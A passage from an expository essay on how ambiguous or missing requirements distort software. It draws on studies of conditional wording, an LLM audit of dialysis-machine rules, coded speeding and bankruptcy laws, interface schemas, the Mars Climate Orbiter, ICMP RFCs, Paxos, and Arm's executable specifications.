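| Cause an error | Message appears | Message appears |
| Run without an error | Nothing; either result passes | No message appears |

A program that always displays the error message satisfies e₁ ⇒ e₂. Only the test in the bottom row would catch it, and a tester who reads the sentence as e₁ ⇒ e₂ has no reason to write that test.

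The even split probably overstates how many different programs these people would write. Someone who answers that the sentence leaves the case open has read it correctly, logically speaking, and may still build a program that stays quiet when nothing is wrong. The split matters more for testers and for tools that turn sentences into tests or formulas, because each test or formula has to follow one reading. Fischbach and colleagues suggest that such a tool should show people the test for the missing condition so they can confirm whether it is right. They also recommend writing out the negative case in the requirement, for instance with an "otherwise". According to them, the originators of the EARS template read every conditional as e₁ ⇔ e₂, which works for readers who know the convention.

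Timing produced more disagreement. Propositional logic, which the formulas above use, has no notion of time, so Fischbach and colleagues turned to linear temporal logic. It adds the symbols □ ("at every moment"), ○ ("at the next moment") and ◇ ("now or at some later moment"). For a condition F and a consequence G there are three possibilities:

□(F ⇒ G) (G happens at the same time as F)

□(F ⇒ ○G) (G happens immediately afterwards)

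□(F ⇒ ◇G) (G happens at some point)

If the message first appears ten steps after the error, the program satisfies only the formula with ◇. A tester who expected the message at once would report a bug.

How much the participants agreed depended on the conjunction. With "while", most took the two events to be simultaneous (84 of the 104 for one sentence and 73 for another). Almost nobody read "after" that way, but participants were divided between "immediately" and "at some point". They agreed least about "if" and "when". For one sentence with "when", 34 people chose the same time, 43 chose immediately afterwards, 19 chose some later point, and the rest thought timing was irrelevant. Only two of the twelve sentences got the same pair of answers to the two questions from more than half of the participants.

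Even specialists can make mistakes when they turn a reading into a formula. To express that no error also means no message, Fischbach and colleagues add the formula □(¬F ⇒ ¬◇G), which they paraphrase to mean that if F (the error) does not occur, G (the message) does not occur either. Taken literally, the formula is much stronger, because it rules out the message from any error-free moment onward. A machine that starts up without an error could then never show the message, even if an error occurs later. They presumably meant that no message appears unless an error has come first.

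Readers disagreed even when they knew the subject. The car-door sentences and their abstract copies differ only in the names of the events. The share of answers that left the missing condition open was 45% for the door and 55% for the abstract version, so knowing how a car door should behave moved readers somewhat towards the stricter reading. For the aerospace sentences, which the researchers assumed few participants would know much about, the share was 53.1%. Years of experience made no detectable difference on this question.

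The sample is limited because Fischbach and colleagues found participants through their own contacts and a German professional association. As a result, 94.2% worked in Germany, and 94.2% were not native English speakers. German uses *wenn* for both "if" and "when", which may account for some of the confusion over timing. Native speakers might agree more. But many companies have non-native speakers working from English requirements, and for them this is the right sample. The participants also read each sentence without a surrounding document or anyone to ask, while most real readers have both.

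### Sixty-four rules for a dialysis machine

Surveys like this need a hundred willing people. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) tried using an AI model instead to find ambiguous requirements. They took 64 published safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement into a logical formula five times, with the randomness turned up so that the results could differ.

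The formulas were then compared using an SMT solver, a program that finds a situation satisfying a given set of conditions or determines that none exists. For two formulas A and B, the solver looks for a situation that A allows and B excludes, and then for one that B allows and A excludes. If neither exists, the formulas mean the same thing. Otherwise, the solver returns a situation that one allows and the other excludes.

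Twelve of the 64 requirements (18.8%) turned out to have more than one meaning. Two of them set limits for detecting air in the blood line, at 0.2 mL of air when the flow is 0 to 200 mL per minute and 0.3 mL when it is 200 to 400. A flow of exactly 200 is an endpoint of both ranges, and some of the model's formulas included it in a range while others did not. If both ranges include it, the limit must be both 0.2 and 0.3 mL, which is impossible. If neither does, there is no limit at that flow. A human reader could easily miss this because both sentences look clear.

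Hall and Eiers next gave the solver's examples to the model and had it rewrite the twelve requirements until repeated translations agreed. They report that pairwise agreement between formulas rose from 44.0% to 100%, but the 44.0% is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Five formulas make ten pairs per requirement, or 640 pairs in all. The 52 requirements that showed no disagreement account for 520 of these, so agreement over all pairs must have started at 81% or more. Hall and Eiers also list one requirement with 14 different formulas, which is impossible with five attempts. The 44.0% may come from a different set of comparisons, in which case the two percentages are not directly comparable.

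The model's clarifications are more revealing than the percentages. It put a flow of exactly 200 in the lower range. That may be the safer choice, because the machine then reacts to a smaller amount of air, but the model made it, rather than the machine's designers. Hall and Eiers intend a user to review the final wording, but the reported 100% doesn't depend on anyone having done so.

The requirement with the 14 formulas fared worse. It concerned the pump that adds an anticoagulant to keep the blood from clotting. The original had the pump dose "at the set rate or set volume", but the rewritten version has it dose "at exactly the set rate" and drops the option of a set volume. All the formulas now agree, partly because the requirement covers less. If a doctor sets a volume, the new requirement doesn't oblige the machine to follow it.

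### Agreement is not intent

One model generates all five formulas from the same text, so if it tends strongly towards one interpretation, all five will probably share it. "Remove duplicates" might well pass the test for this reason, with five formulas that agree but are all wrong for the organiser.

Disagreement is more informative because it shows that the translation depends on something the text left open, though that may be trivial. In one of the twelve flagged requirements, the only substantive changes were rewordings such as "put the machine in bypass" to "activate bypass mode". Hall and Eiers required the model to use a fixed list of 85 variables, and the formulas may have differed only because the model chose different ones. They acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence of whether a formula is faithful to the intent behind a requirement.

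Human readers, too, may agree on a meaning the customer did not intend. De Bruijn and Dekkers rewrote five of the ambiguous Dutch requirements using the rules in Berry's handbook. This took half a day and nearly doubled their average length, from 25 words to 46. The panel then agreed on the meaning of four. Removing the ambiguity from the fifth would have meant prescribing a particular solution, which the customer had not asked for. Nobody checked the new wording with the customer, so the panel may have agreed on the two researchers' guess rather than on what he wanted.

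### How much harm it does

If readers disagree this often, one would expect ambiguous requirements to wreck projects. The few studies that have checked found surprisingly little damage.

The Dutch project is the most striking case because it failed. It began in December 2007 and ended in May 2009, after an independent test team had found more than 100 blocking issues. By then it had taken over 40,000 working hours instead of the planned 10,000. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements were an important cause. The requirements were certainly ambiguous, since the three professionals on the panel, reading separately, disagreed about the meaning of 66 of the 102 in the sample.

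De Bruijn and Dekkers then traced the causes of 40 of the serious issues. They included the five that looked most likely to come from ambiguity and chose the other 35 at random. Only one of the 40 was caused by ambiguity. The requirement was for batch processing to finish "within a reasonable time frame", and the contractor never found out what the customer considered reasonable. Improving the speed took about 550 hours, or 2% of the overrun.

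According to Ribeiro, Philippo and colleagues found much the same in a successful project. They attributed three of 100 defects to ambiguity, and all three were cheap to repair. Ribeiro objected that random samples could miss a rare but expensive ambiguity, so she searched for the kind that people overlook, but she found no expensive ones either. In all four cases she could ask about, the whole team had understood the sentence the same way, and the chief engineer reported no damage. Ribeiro and Berry (2020) conclude in *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications* that a serious requirements process is enough to bring everybody to the same interpretation, whether or not they are aware of it.

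Part of the explanation is that people who read a requirement differently would often still write the same program. One Dutch requirement was that it be possible to change the start and end date of a process. The reviewers were sure they had understood it differently, but de Bruijn and Dekkers could hardly imagine them building different solutions. The people who disagreed about the error message might also have built the same thing.

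The researchers favour conversation as the explanation. In the Dutch project, the contractor knew from the start that the text was unclear and spent 180 hours on workshops with the customer to clarify it. The workshops plausibly explain why so few of the 66 ambiguities caused trouble, although communication was far from ideal. The customer never formally agreed to the resulting design, and the testers, who had little contact with the developers, judged the program by the original document.

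Conversation cannot have worked in the same way in Ribeiro's projects, because nobody had noticed the four ambiguities and so nobody can have asked about them. She attributes the agreement to norms and business processes that everyone on the team understood, and thinks that continual discussion of the project helped to create this understanding. If so, talking helps even with questions that nobody raises, but only among people who have worked together for some time, since a newcomer or an outside contractor would not have the same background. All three of her projects came from one company that took requirements seriously and gave its teams enough time.

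None of these studies compared similar projects with and without conversation, so its role remains a reasonable guess. They would also all miss a misreading that everyone shared. An issue appears in a tracker only when somebody notices that the program differs from what they expected. If the contractor and the testers shared a misreading, as the developer and the tester might in the prize draw, de Bruijn and Dekkers had no issue to examine.

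The low defect counts are therefore good evidence that teams rarely suffer from ambiguities they know about, but weaker evidence about ambiguities they haven't noticed. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that a document with a good reputation might be more dangerous than the one they studied, because developers would be less likely to question it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Their figures also suggest that the contractor was worrying about the wrong defect in the document. Of the 40 issues, 27 were behaviour that the contractor accepted as an error in the program. De Bruijn and Dekkers looked more closely at 13 of these and could find no requirement for nine of them.

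## What is never written down, and how coders fill the gaps

A requirement was apparently missing for nine of the errors in the Dutch project. When a requirement is missing, the developer or AI model writing the code still has to make the program do something. Developers often don't realise that they are making a decision.

### Things too familiar to mention

People leave out what they assume everybody knows. Speed limits, for example, come with unwritten leniency. Driving at 31 miles per hour where the limit is 30 is illegal, but the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* notes that drivers usually aren't stopped for exceeding the limit by a few miles per hour. Police officers and cameras catch only a fraction of those who go faster. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) refers to laws "created with implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion".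 Nobody had much reason to write the leniency down while human officers enforced the limit, so a programmer who automates enforcement has only the number on the sign to work from.

Sometimes a designer can add the missing part, as with red-light cameras, which often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. But a written tolerance of five miles per hour would in effect raise a speed limit of 30 to 35, and drivers might then expect a few more on top. A police officer can also let someone off for a reason that nobody listed beforehand, whereas the designer of an algorithm has to make all such decisions in advance. For this reason, Hartzog and colleagues would rather keep people, and some inefficiency, in the process than set "principles of forgiveness in stone", though they accept that automated enforcement is more consistent and can reduce bias.

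### Four hand-offs

A detail that the organiser of the prize draw does have in mind may still get lost at one of the four hand-offs between her intent and the code. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a detail survives each hand-off with probability 0.9, whatever happened at the others. The probability that it survives all four is

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

If her request has ten such details, six or seven of them will reach the program on average. The chance that all ten do is about 1.5%.

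The 0.9 is an assumption, and real details vary in how likely they are to survive a hand-off. The ones she finds most obvious are probably the most likely to be lost at the first hand-off, before the analyst has written anything. The developer may still guess a lost detail correctly. If he does so half the time, the probability that the detail is right in the program is 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.5, or 0.83.

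The calculation is more useful for deciding whom to ask. A developer who checks with the analyst can recover only what the analyst still knows, but the organiser can restore a detail lost at any stage. If somebody goes through the finished program with her and catches four out of five missing details, the probability that a detail survives rises from 0.66 to 0.93. To achieve the same result through more careful hand-offs alone, each hand-off would have to preserve a detail with a probability of about 0.98.

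### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

Programmers can fill the same gap very differently. In "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?" (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti gave 52 programmers the speed readings from a car on an hour-long commute. Each programmer worked alone and wrote a program that counted violations of the speed limit and issued mock tickets. Although they had exact figures for both the speed and the limit, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit.

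A few invented readings show how this can happen. The limit is 30 miles per hour and the sensor takes one reading a second:

29, 31, 32, 31, 30, 29, 31, 33, 36, 37, 36, 31, 29

| When the program issues a ticket | Tickets |
|---|---|
| For every reading above 30 | 9 |
| For every reading more than 5 mph above the limit | 3 |
| For every unbroken stretch above 30 | 2 |
| Once per trip, if any reading is above 30 | 1 |
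| For every stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

Two unstated choices account for these differences. The first is how much speeding to tolerate. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report on the talk at which Hartzog and Conti presented the results, describes it as a choice between the letter of the law, with a ticket for every violation, and its intent, with some allowance for minor ones. The second is where one offence ends and the next begins. Shay and her co-authors point out that officers, unlike sensors, cannot track a car's speed continuously. Lawmakers left this choice out for a different reason than the first, since the question hardly arose before continuous readings were available. The researchers add that a programmer might also make the seriousness of the offence depend on how long the speeding lasted.

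It is easy to answer the question about separate offences without noticing it. The most obvious program looks like this:

```python
for speed in readings:
    if speed > limit:
        issue_ticket()
```

The program issues one ticket per reading. The programmer may never have considered whether nine seconds of speeding should count as nine offences. A sensor that took ten readings a second would produce about ten times as many tickets for the same drive. To issue one ticket per stretch of speeding, the program has to remember whether the previous reading was also above the limit, and a programmer adds that only after thinking about the problem.

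All the programmers worked from the same driving data, so differences in measurement can't explain the spread in ticket counts. The researchers attribute it to legal assumptions by people with no legal training. Some of it could also be ordinary programming mistakes, which ticket counts don't distinguish from deliberate choices. If even one reading is above the limit, any way of grouping the readings still produces at least one ticket, so a program that issued none must have included some tolerance or contained a bug. A program that issued one ticket per reading had neither tolerance nor grouping. The range doesn't show how many programs were near either end.

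The experiment also shows that people sometimes form a preference only after they see a result. Robohub reports that when the programmers were asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exception for herself. This may mean only that people dislike getting tickets. The drive itself gave a better reason to reconsider, because hills pushed the car over the speed limit even when the cruise control was set to it. Someone who had approved of a ticket for every reading above the limit might well change her mind after seeing a driver ticketed because of a hill.

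Laws that governments apply also have such gaps. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) examines the Italian electoral law using the results of the 2022 general election. The law leaves the counting algorithm open, and the choice of algorithm changes who gets a seat. The paper traces every affected seat to a named person. Merigoux and colleagues, whose work is mentioned in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), used legal analysis and interviews to find interpretive "micro-choices" in housing benefits. Shay and her co-authors concluded that somebody with the authority to make rules should make such decisions, and warned against leaving them to outside contractors.

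### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

To mark the speeding programs right or wrong, someone must first decide how many tickets the driver deserved. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) chose a text whose correct reading the courts had partly settled, an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code listing debts that a person still owes after bankruptcy. The list includes debts from fraud and "domestic support obligations" such as child support. It also includes certain educational debts, unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt is considered separately, so someone with both child support and a student loan must keep paying the child support but may be free of the loan if repaying it would cause undue hardship.

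The participants were 19 programmers, all students or recent graduates, and six law students. Five programmers worked alone, eight worked in pairs and six had a law student as a partner, which made 15 teams. Each team had up to five hours to build a web tool that asked users about their situation and told them whether the excerpt applied. The teams could look things up online.

Thirteen of the 15 tools had the wrong structure, so they gave wrong or incomplete advice about the three types of debt. Some teams believed anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. Their tools stopped asking about other debts as soon as a user reported child support, so she might never learn that she could get rid of her student loan. Several teams thought a fraudster could escape his debts by enrolling as a student. One programmer found this odd but accepted it: "which doesn't seem right.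 But that seems like what it's saying."

The error is partly an omission and partly a misreading. The excerpt omits the instruction to consider each debt separately, which a bankruptcy lawyer wouldn't need. But the undue hardship exception is in the item on educational debts, so a careful reader could have seen that it has nothing to do with fraud.

Most of the programmers relied on the wording alone. They spent a median of seven minutes on legal research, while the law students spent 31. When they searched, they often looked up single words without the context of bankruptcy. One, for example, found the tax-law definition of "dependents" and looked no further. Only one team of programmers got the structure right. One partner thought that the items depended on each other, but the other looked up the provision, found an explanation by the National Consumer Law Center and changed their partner's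 mind.

Because every team had the same excerpt, the differences between the tools must come from the people and how they worked. The experiment can't show how much the text and its readers each contributed to the 13 failures. To find out, researchers would have to give similar teams a version with the sentence "Assess each debt separately" added and count how many still got it wrong. The participants were inexperienced and had only an afternoon. Escher and colleagues consider these conditions close to those of legal hackathons and many nonprofit projects, and caution against applying the results to companies that have refined their tax software over decades.

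### What got lost between lawyer and programmer

Adding a law student made little difference. Five of the six teams with a law student built a tool with the wrong structure, as did eight of the nine teams without one. The groups are far too small to show whether legal help reduces the error rate somewhat, but the researchers could use over 100 hours of recordings to follow what happened to the law students' knowledge.

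The law students made no errors when they discussed the law directly, and several said outright that each debt counts separately. That knowledge was lost when they passed it to the programmers. They first gave instructions orally, and the programmers often repeated them back incorrectly. Five of the six teams then wrote a design, usually an outline of questions with notes on what to do after each answer. In one outline, nothing indicated whether the tool should stop or continue after a "yes" to the third question. In several other teams, the law student gave no instructions for people with more than one type of debt, so the programmer had to guess.

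The programmers then trusted the written design more than the person who had written it. Some followed instructions in the outline that their partner had already corrected aloud. When one law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question, the programmer pointed at the outline and said any problem must be in the questions, because "I don't really know the logic inside of this." The team made no further changes. A programmer who has the outline but doesn't know the reasons for it cannot tell a mistake from something intended. Another programmer departed from the law student's flowchart, removing some messages and paths and adding others.

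In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. Those teams therefore lacked the check with the source that raises 0.66 to 0.93 in the illustration, even though the law student was on the same video call.

At least one fault was already in the flowchart, which ended as soon as a user reported a debt from fraud and so gave no advice on any other debts. Its author never explained why, and the researchers couldn't determine whether he had misunderstood the law or had trouble turning it into a flowchart.

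The mixed team that got the structure right worked differently. The law student read court decisions aloud and learned what the program's files were for, and the programmer asked questions that led to changes in the design. They wrote their final design in pseudocode, with explicit branches for each case, and the tool combined separate advice on each type of debt into its answer. One success proves little about the method, but the pseudocode plausibly helped, because its author has to state what happens after every answer, which the outlines left unclear.

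### Sharpening a vague standard

The excerpt also does not define "undue hardship", so judges decide case by case what qualifies. Most US courts follow the Brunner standard, which requires the debtor to prove that she could not maintain a "minimal" standard of living if she had to repay the loan, that this is likely to last, and that she has made good-faith efforts to repay. The other courts let the judge weigh her resources, her expenses and any other relevant facts. A programmer who reads only the excerpt will find neither standard.

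| What the tool did with "undue hardship" | Nine teams of programmers | Six teams with a law student |
|---|---|---|
| Left it out, so that nobody could escape educational debt | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated the phrase and let the user decide | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Used a stricter version of the courts' standards | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

The six teams that repeated the phrase added nothing to the law and left the user to fill the gap, though the user may well know less about bankruptcy than anyone else involved. Three teams of programmers had come across the Brunner standard online but left it out. The two teams that used disability law copied a definition about employers into a tool for debtors.

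The law students knew how judges apply the standard, but changed it because they believed that a program needs sharp boundaries. Many of them replaced the "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, about $30,000 a year for a household of four, although many courts have released debtors who did not live in poverty. One tool asked users whether they would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", but judges have also allowed debtors some small pleasures, such as watching television or keeping a pet. The intent was lost here because people who understood it misjudged what code can do. They could have written the tool to explain the courts' standards and report that the outcome was uncertain, and one team did send its users to a lawyer.

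Escher and colleagues ask whether coders systematically make rules harsher when they make them precise, but leave the question open. Five tools built around a single phrase are not enough evidence to answer it. A precise rule need not be harsher, since a programmer could equally well set the income threshold above the poverty line. Some of the speeding programs issued a ticket for every reading, which is stricter than any police officer would be, while others let the driver off entirely.

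### Why nobody noticed

All 15 teams tested their tools, but the participants did not recognise the errors. Sixteen of the 19 programmers and four of the six law students were willing to put their tool on a website that gives legal advice. Fifteen programmers, but none of the law students, agreed that court clerks without legal training could record the tool's output as the official outcome of a case. The law students thought their tools were too crude for a court, but they had not noticed that the tools gave wrong answers.

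The two programmers who had discussed the law at length with their partners also refused to let the courts use their tools. One explained, "While my software works, I am unsure about my understanding of the law." The doubt was justified, because the tool ran but had the wrong structure. The other programmer belonged to the mixed team that had got the structure right.

Having a lawyer read the code doesn't guarantee that it matches the law either. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for writing laws as code, reports a test in which French lawyers got a two-hour introduction and then read a program with a deliberate bug. Seven lawyers said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, and two of those seven spotted the bug. The paper describes this as very encouraging after so little training, and the lawyers were working with American tax law, which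 they didn't know well. But the bug was in the code they were reading, which probably made it easier to spot than something the code left out.

An omission is harder to test for, because someone who hasn't thought of a debtor with two types of debt won't invent one as a test case. The researchers found the errors by inventing such debtors. One programmer who had worked alone was happy for courts to use the tool once a lawyer had checked its results, since it had only four yes-or-no questions and about ten possible outcomes. But that tool was among the 13 with the wrong structure, and a lawyer could approve every outcome without noticing that some advice was missing.

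## What machine-readable interfaces preserve and what they leave out

Some of the bankruptcy tools went wrong because a programmer had to guess what an outline meant. People who connect two programs run the same risk, often without having met. If they describe the connection in a machine-readable form, software can check part of it.

### How an interface description works

Suppose one program reports each firing of a spacecraft's thrusters, and another uses the reports to calculate the course. Their authors first declare what a report contains. In JSON Schema, the declaration could look like this:

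```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "thruster": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 4},
    "impulse":  {"type": "number", "minimum": 0}
  },
  "required": ["thruster", "impulse"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Impulse is force multiplied by how long it acts. Every report must have a thruster number from 1 to 4 and an impulse of zero or more. The `required` and `additionalProperties` lines are easy to forget, and without them JSON Schema treats both fields as optional and allows any number of extra fields.

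The authors then declare the operations. OpenAPI is a format for describing web services, and an OpenAPI file lists the addresses of a service with the requests and responses that belong to each:

```yaml
paths:
  /firings:
    post:
      operationId: reportFiring
      requestBody:
        required: true
        content:
          application/json:
            schema:
              $ref: "#/components/schemas/Firing"
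      responses:
        "201": {description: Firing recorded}
        "400": {description: Report rejected}
```

The `$ref` line refers to the schema above, which the authors store in the same file under the name "Firing". Tools can generate code from the file. The sender gets a function with the right arguments and the receiver gets the skeleton of a program that handles reports, so neither has to copy the field names by hand. Another tool turns the schema into a validator, which checks each message on arrival:

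| Message | Result |
|---|---|
| `{"thruster": 2, "impulse": 1.5}` | Accepted |
| `{"thruster": 2, "impulse": "1.5 newton-seconds"}` | Rejected, because the impulse is text and not a number |

Only the rejected message included the unit. The sender would probably fix it by deleting "newton-seconds". The receiver then could not tell 1.5 newton-seconds from 1.5 pound-force-seconds, which is about 4.45 times as much. The schema could state the unit under JSON Schema's `description` keyword, but validators ignore that text.

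Machine-readable interfaces preserve names, types, ranges and required fields well. In the earlier illustration, a detail survived each hand-off with a probability of 0.9. For a detail in the schema, the probability should be close to 1, as long as everybody has the current file and runs the validator. Anything the schema leaves out still has to be explained in prose.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

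NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program wrote impulses in pound-force-seconds and another read them as newton-seconds (*Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report*, 1999).

Sunlight pressing on the orbiter's solar array gradually built up momentum in the flywheels that controlled its orientation. The orbiter fired small thrusters to remove this momentum, and each firing also changed its course a little. Software on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing and wrote it to a file for the navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Software Interface Specification prescribed the file's format and the unit, newton-seconds. The ground software used pound-force-seconds instead, so the navigators' software counted only about 22% of each firing's effect.

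The interface document preserved the requirement, but nothing enforced it. According to a later NASA summary (2009), neither the programmers nor the testers used the specification properly, and the investigators found no evidence of complete end-to-end testing.

The same files also had format errors, which people noticed much sooner. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators couldn't use the files, so they relied on e-mails from the contractor to learn when a firing took place and estimated its effect themselves. They began using the files in April 1999, once the format was correct, but the files still had the wrong unit. Within a week the navigators noticed that the files understated the effect of the firings, but they reported this only informally and never found the reason.

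The planned distance from Mars at closest approach was 226 kilometres. In the final week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The orbiter could survive at 80 kilometres. After the loss, calculations with the correct unit put the closest approach at 57 kilometres.

Other mistakes compounded the unit error. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, partly because engineers had dropped a daily turn of the spacecraft that would have cancelled the build-up of momentum. Nobody told the navigators about this change. The orbiter's own software also calculated the effect of each firing in the right unit and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. NASA thinks that comparing the two sets of figures early on might have exposed the error.

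### What a unit type would catch

A programmer can make the unit part of the type:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Impulse:
    newton_seconds: float

def from_pound_force_seconds(value: float) -> Impulse:
    return Impulse(newton_seconds=value * 4.44822)

def report_firing(thruster: int, impulse: Impulse) -> None: ...

report_firing(2, 1.5)                            # a type checker rejects this
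report_firing(2, from_pound_force_seconds(1.5))  # reports 6.67 newton-seconds
```

When an interface's types include units, the type checker rejects a bare number before the program runs, so whoever writes the call has to decide which unit the number is in.

This protection ends when the program writes the number to a file or sends it over a network, because the file contains only digits. The unit has to go into the message as well, and the schema has to require it:

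```json
"impulse": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "value": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
    "unit":  {"const": "N.s"}
  },
  "required": ["value", "unit"]
}
```

A sender who labels the value "lbf.s" now gets an error with the first message. That error would probably have saved the orbiter, but a programmer in a hurry might change the label to "N.s" and leave the number unconverted. The validator would accept the message, because it can compare the label with the schema but can't check the number against the thruster's actual impulse.

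*The Specification Spectrum* describes more powerful types that can require a number to be greater than zero, or two matrices to have matching dimensions before a program multiplies them. These types rule out matrices of the wrong shape, but a matrix of the right shape can still contain the wrong data, such as last year's, so the essay's claim that they remove underspecification completely is too strong.

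A unit type also doesn't specify when to send the report. The navigators might need it within minutes of a firing, or only once a day. If a report never arrives, the receiver could assume that no thruster fired, estimate the impulse from earlier firings, or stop and alert somebody. The schema above requires an impulse in every report, but it can't ensure that a report is sent. If a sensor fails, a sender may fill the required field with 0 to get the message accepted, and the receiver will interpret this as a firing that had no effect. The interface has to include rules for these cases, which authors usually write in prose.

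### Protocols for people who never meet

Internet protocols depend heavily on prose, because programmers in different companies and decades have to write programs that work together. Most of what they share is a set of English documents called RFCs (Requests for Comments), which describe the protocols. Brooker cites RFCs and OpenAPI files as examples of the precise specifications that developers sometimes receive. RFCs are more careful than most requirements documents, but readers still misunderstand them.

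Yen, Lévai and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Automated Protocol Disambiguation and Code Generation*, examined 39 student programs from a graduate networking course. Each implemented ICMP, the protocol behind the `ping` command, from its 1981 standard and related RFCs. Linux's `ping` could correctly read the replies of 24 programs. One program didn't compile, and 14 had errors. Some of the errors may have been ordinary programming slips. For example, four of the 14 programs confused the order in which networks send bytes with the order in which computers store them.

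The checksum is a better example of a problem with the text. A checksum is a number that the sender calculates from the message so that the receiver can detect damage. The sentence in the standard specifies where in the message the calculation starts but not where it ends. The students came up with seven answers. Some included the header and the contents, some only part of the header, and some a fixed number of bytes such as 8 or 36.

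Yen and colleagues built SAGE to find such problems. It translates each sentence of a standard into logical forms, one for each way of parsing the sentence. An ambiguous sentence in the ICMP standard could start with as many as 46. SAGE then discards the forms that make no sense in a networking document. If more than one remains, or if SAGE couldn't produce any, a person has to rewrite the sentence. Finally, SAGE generates code from the logical forms and tests it.

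Five of the 87 pieces of text in the ICMP standard needed rewriting at the parsing stage. One of them describes how to turn a request into a reply and ends with an instruction to recompute "the checksum". This could refer to either of two checksums, because the ICMP message travels inside an IP packet that has its own.

Six more sentences each had a single logical form, but the code generated from them failed the tests. They were variants of a sentence in which an identifier for matching requests with replies "may be zero". The sentence leaves open whether this applies to the sender, the receiver or both. The paper's explanation, in which the receiver sets the identifier to zero in the reply, seems to be mistaken. Elsewhere in the ICMP standard, the receiver returns the identifier it got, and a sender with several open requests could hardly match the replies otherwise.

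SAGE detected these six sentences only because somebody had written tests with the right behaviour in mind. After the rewriting, the generated code worked with the Linux versions of `ping` and `traceroute`. That is a good result for a simple protocol. SAGE could not yet handle TCP, which carries most of the internet's traffic and has much more complicated rules for what to do in each state.

A reference implementation, a program that a standard's authors write as a model, may not settle such questions because, as Yen and colleagues note, its authors may not notice the ambiguities either. Vendors also often write their code directly from the document, partly to avoid claims on their intellectual property, and may do so many years later.

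### One sentence about Paxos

Even an expert who is trying hard to write simply can write an ambiguous sentence. Paxos is an algorithm that lets several servers agree on a value even if some of them fail or messages arrive late. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) has a one-sentence abstract: "The Paxos algorithm, when presented in plain English, is very simple." After an Amazon engineer contacted him in 2015, Lamport wrote that one sentence in the paper is ambiguous and that anyone who interprets it the wrong way gets an incorrect algorithm, according to notes from Harvard that quote him. He refused to correct the sentence or say which one it is.

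*The Bug in Paxos Made Simple* (Brooker, 2021) discusses a bug that Brooker later described as common in Paxos implementations and a direct result of the ambiguity of prose. He sees the bug as a sign of how hard it is to describe even fairly simple protocols in text, and doesn't blame Lamport's writing.

A simplified version of the rules shows how such a bug can arise. Before a machine sends out a numbered proposal, it asks a majority of the servers to promise to refuse any proposal with a lower number. It also asks them which proposal they have already accepted, and if there is one, it has to adopt that value. A server accepts a proposal unless it has promised to refuse it. Once a majority of the servers accept the same proposal, its value is final. Take three servers, A, B and C:

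1. One machine gets promises from A and B for proposal 1, and then stalls.
2. Another machine gets promises from A and B for proposal 2 and sends it to B and C with the value "blue". Both accept, so blue is final.
3. The stalled machine recovers and sends proposal 1 to B and C with the value "red". B refuses because of its promise. C never made a promise, so it accepts and overwrites blue with red.
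4. A third machine asks A and C about proposal 3. A has accepted nothing and C reports red, so the machine proposes red, and A and C accept it.

The servers have now settled on both blue and red, which Paxos is meant to prevent. To avoid this, C has to treat accepting proposal 2 as a promise to refuse lower-numbered proposals. A programmer who takes "unless it has promised" literally will not write the code for this. A schema for the messages wouldn't help, because every message in the example has the right fields with the right types.

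A precise description doesn't guarantee a correct program if people still have to turn it into code by hand. Raft, an algorithm that lets a group of servers agree on shared data, has a detailed implementation guide and a specification in the mathematical language TLA+. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, reports bugs in every Raft implementation it has tested and names four of them. The company chose which implementations to test and is reporting its own product's success.

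### A processor manual that runs

Arm designs the processors in most mobile phones, and its manuals describe what each instruction does. Chip designers rely on these manuals, as do compiler and operating system developers. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project to generate an executable specification from the same materials as the manuals. Readers who are unsure what an instruction does in an unusual case can run the specification instead of debating the wording.

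Running the specification also exposes mistakes. Slides by ARM Research (2017) list 43,000 lines of specification for the larger of two processor families and 15,000 for the smaller, and report tests with 11,000 programs that executed two billion instructions. When the specification and a test program gave different results, either could be wrong. The work also found bugs in Arm's simulators, test suites and processors, which is why Reid says "testing specifications is very much a two-way street". According to Arm (2018), the executable specification was by then part of the official documents, and the architecture team maintained it.

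These tests can find an error only where two artifacts differ. Reid used simulators, test suites and processors together partly because all three are less likely to share a mistake. A later check of the security guarantees still found twelve bugs that extensive testing had missed in the specification of the smaller family, two of them security bugs. An executable specification always gives a definite answer, but it may not be the answer the architects wanted.

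Few projects could copy this approach. Arm already had thousands of test programs and real processors to compare against, and it has the authority to decide what its own instructions mean. The author of a new web service typically has no such tests and only one implementation.

### Drift, and promises nobody made

An interface file can also become outdated. Suppose a developer changes the thruster program so that it sends `null` for the impulse when a sensor fails, but forgets to update the schema. Code that receivers generated from the schema won't handle this case. If they run a validator, they will see the error at once. Otherwise, their programs may crash or, worse, treat `null` as zero.

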